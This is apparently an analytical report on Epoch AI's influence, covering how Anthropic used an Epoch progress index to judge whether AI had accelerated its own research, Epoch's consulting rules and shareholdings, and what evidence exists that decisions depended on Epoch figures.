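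Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was speeding up its own development. Its safety policy has a threshold for models that automate AI research, which can be crossed if progress accelerates dramatically and such automation is probably the cause. Anthropic therefore checks whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. It compared the slopes before and after three possible breaks and found that progress had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast.

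Much of that range is above a doubling, but Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused one. It gave four reasons:

- Staff who had worked on the main advances said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic considered this the most direct evidence but kept the details secret.
- The faster progress came while staff were building Mythos Preview. Any help from AI must have come from earlier models, and the new model's own effect was still to come.
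- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. But research also takes compute, and Anthropic calculated that overall progress had less than doubled. A doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.
- Early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to be exaggerated when Anthropic looked into them.

Outsiders cannot check the interviews, and the argument about timing also means the index can only give a late warning. Still, Anthropic had good reason not to rely on the slope alone, because it had few data points and few benchmarks hard enough for its newest model, and its method resembled the one that had raised many false alarms in simulation.

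Later results support Anthropic's caution. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 162 for Claude Mythos 5.1, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, also recent, scored 161 and 159. All three were above the old trend by a similar margin, so Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump and not the start of permanently faster progress.

Anthropic cited this result in its assessment that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It gave more weight to its staff's daily experience that the model could not replace senior researchers.

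### Epoch's rules and its shares

Besides editorial independence, Epoch's staff consider whether a client makes important decisions about AI and whether they themselves can learn from the work. They prefer projects they can publish. They aim to charge what consultants charge, so that Epoch, a charity, doesn't subsidise its clients, and they put any profit into Epoch's mission, mainly its public research.

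These rules suit a laboratory that wants a public evaluation better than an investor who wants private advice. Editorial independence offers the public little protection if there is nothing to publish. An investor may also pay for a finding because competitors don't have it, so publishing it would reduce its value. Epoch's example of justified secrecy is advice to governments on sensitive topics. Its published questions don't cover whether a client may see a finding before everyone else.

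Epoch's holdings of semiconductor and AI shares raise a related problem, because its estimates of chip sales and AI companies' finances could affect their prices. Staff could be tempted to favour optimistic conclusions, or Epoch could trade on a finding before publishing it. There is no sign that either has happened. The GPT-5 study suggests no bias towards optimism, since in *X-raying OpenAI's unit economics*, *Exponential View* advertised a discussion of why the research had made some optimists more pessimistic.

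Epoch holds the shares as a hedge, so that it has more money if AI advances quickly. But the 2026 grants suggest that its largest donor also gives more when it expects rapid progress, so Epoch may not need the hedge much. It could keep most of the benefit and remove much of the worry by publishing the size of its holdings and having an outside manager do the trading.

### Did a decision depend on an Epoch figure?

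Epoch's 2025 impact survey provides little evidence on this question. Staff asked people how Epoch's research had supported their work and published ten of the replies, all from satisfied users. None is from an investor, and only Shah's is from someone at a company that trains leading models.

Some replies do describe specific uses. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said his team had used the ECI to estimate the recent rate of software progress for a model of when advanced AI will arrive. Adam Kaufman, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, had an AI system turn Epoch's statistics into flashcards to help him remember the numbers. Lifland's example shows the ECI being used in a forecast, but not directly in a decision.

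The public evidence on investors is limited to payments, press citations and the claim that some optimists became more pessimistic. No public record shows that an Epoch figure led anyone to buy or sell a share or make a loan, or led a laboratory to start or change a training run. Investors and laboratories have good reasons to keep such decisions private, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that there are none.

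Anthropic's safety assessments come closest, because they are formal decisions and Anthropic has published how it used a method and data from Epoch to make them. But in April 2026 Anthropic judged its model to be below the threshold even though the index showed faster progress, and in September it relied mainly on its staff's experience. It would probably have reached the same conclusions without the index.
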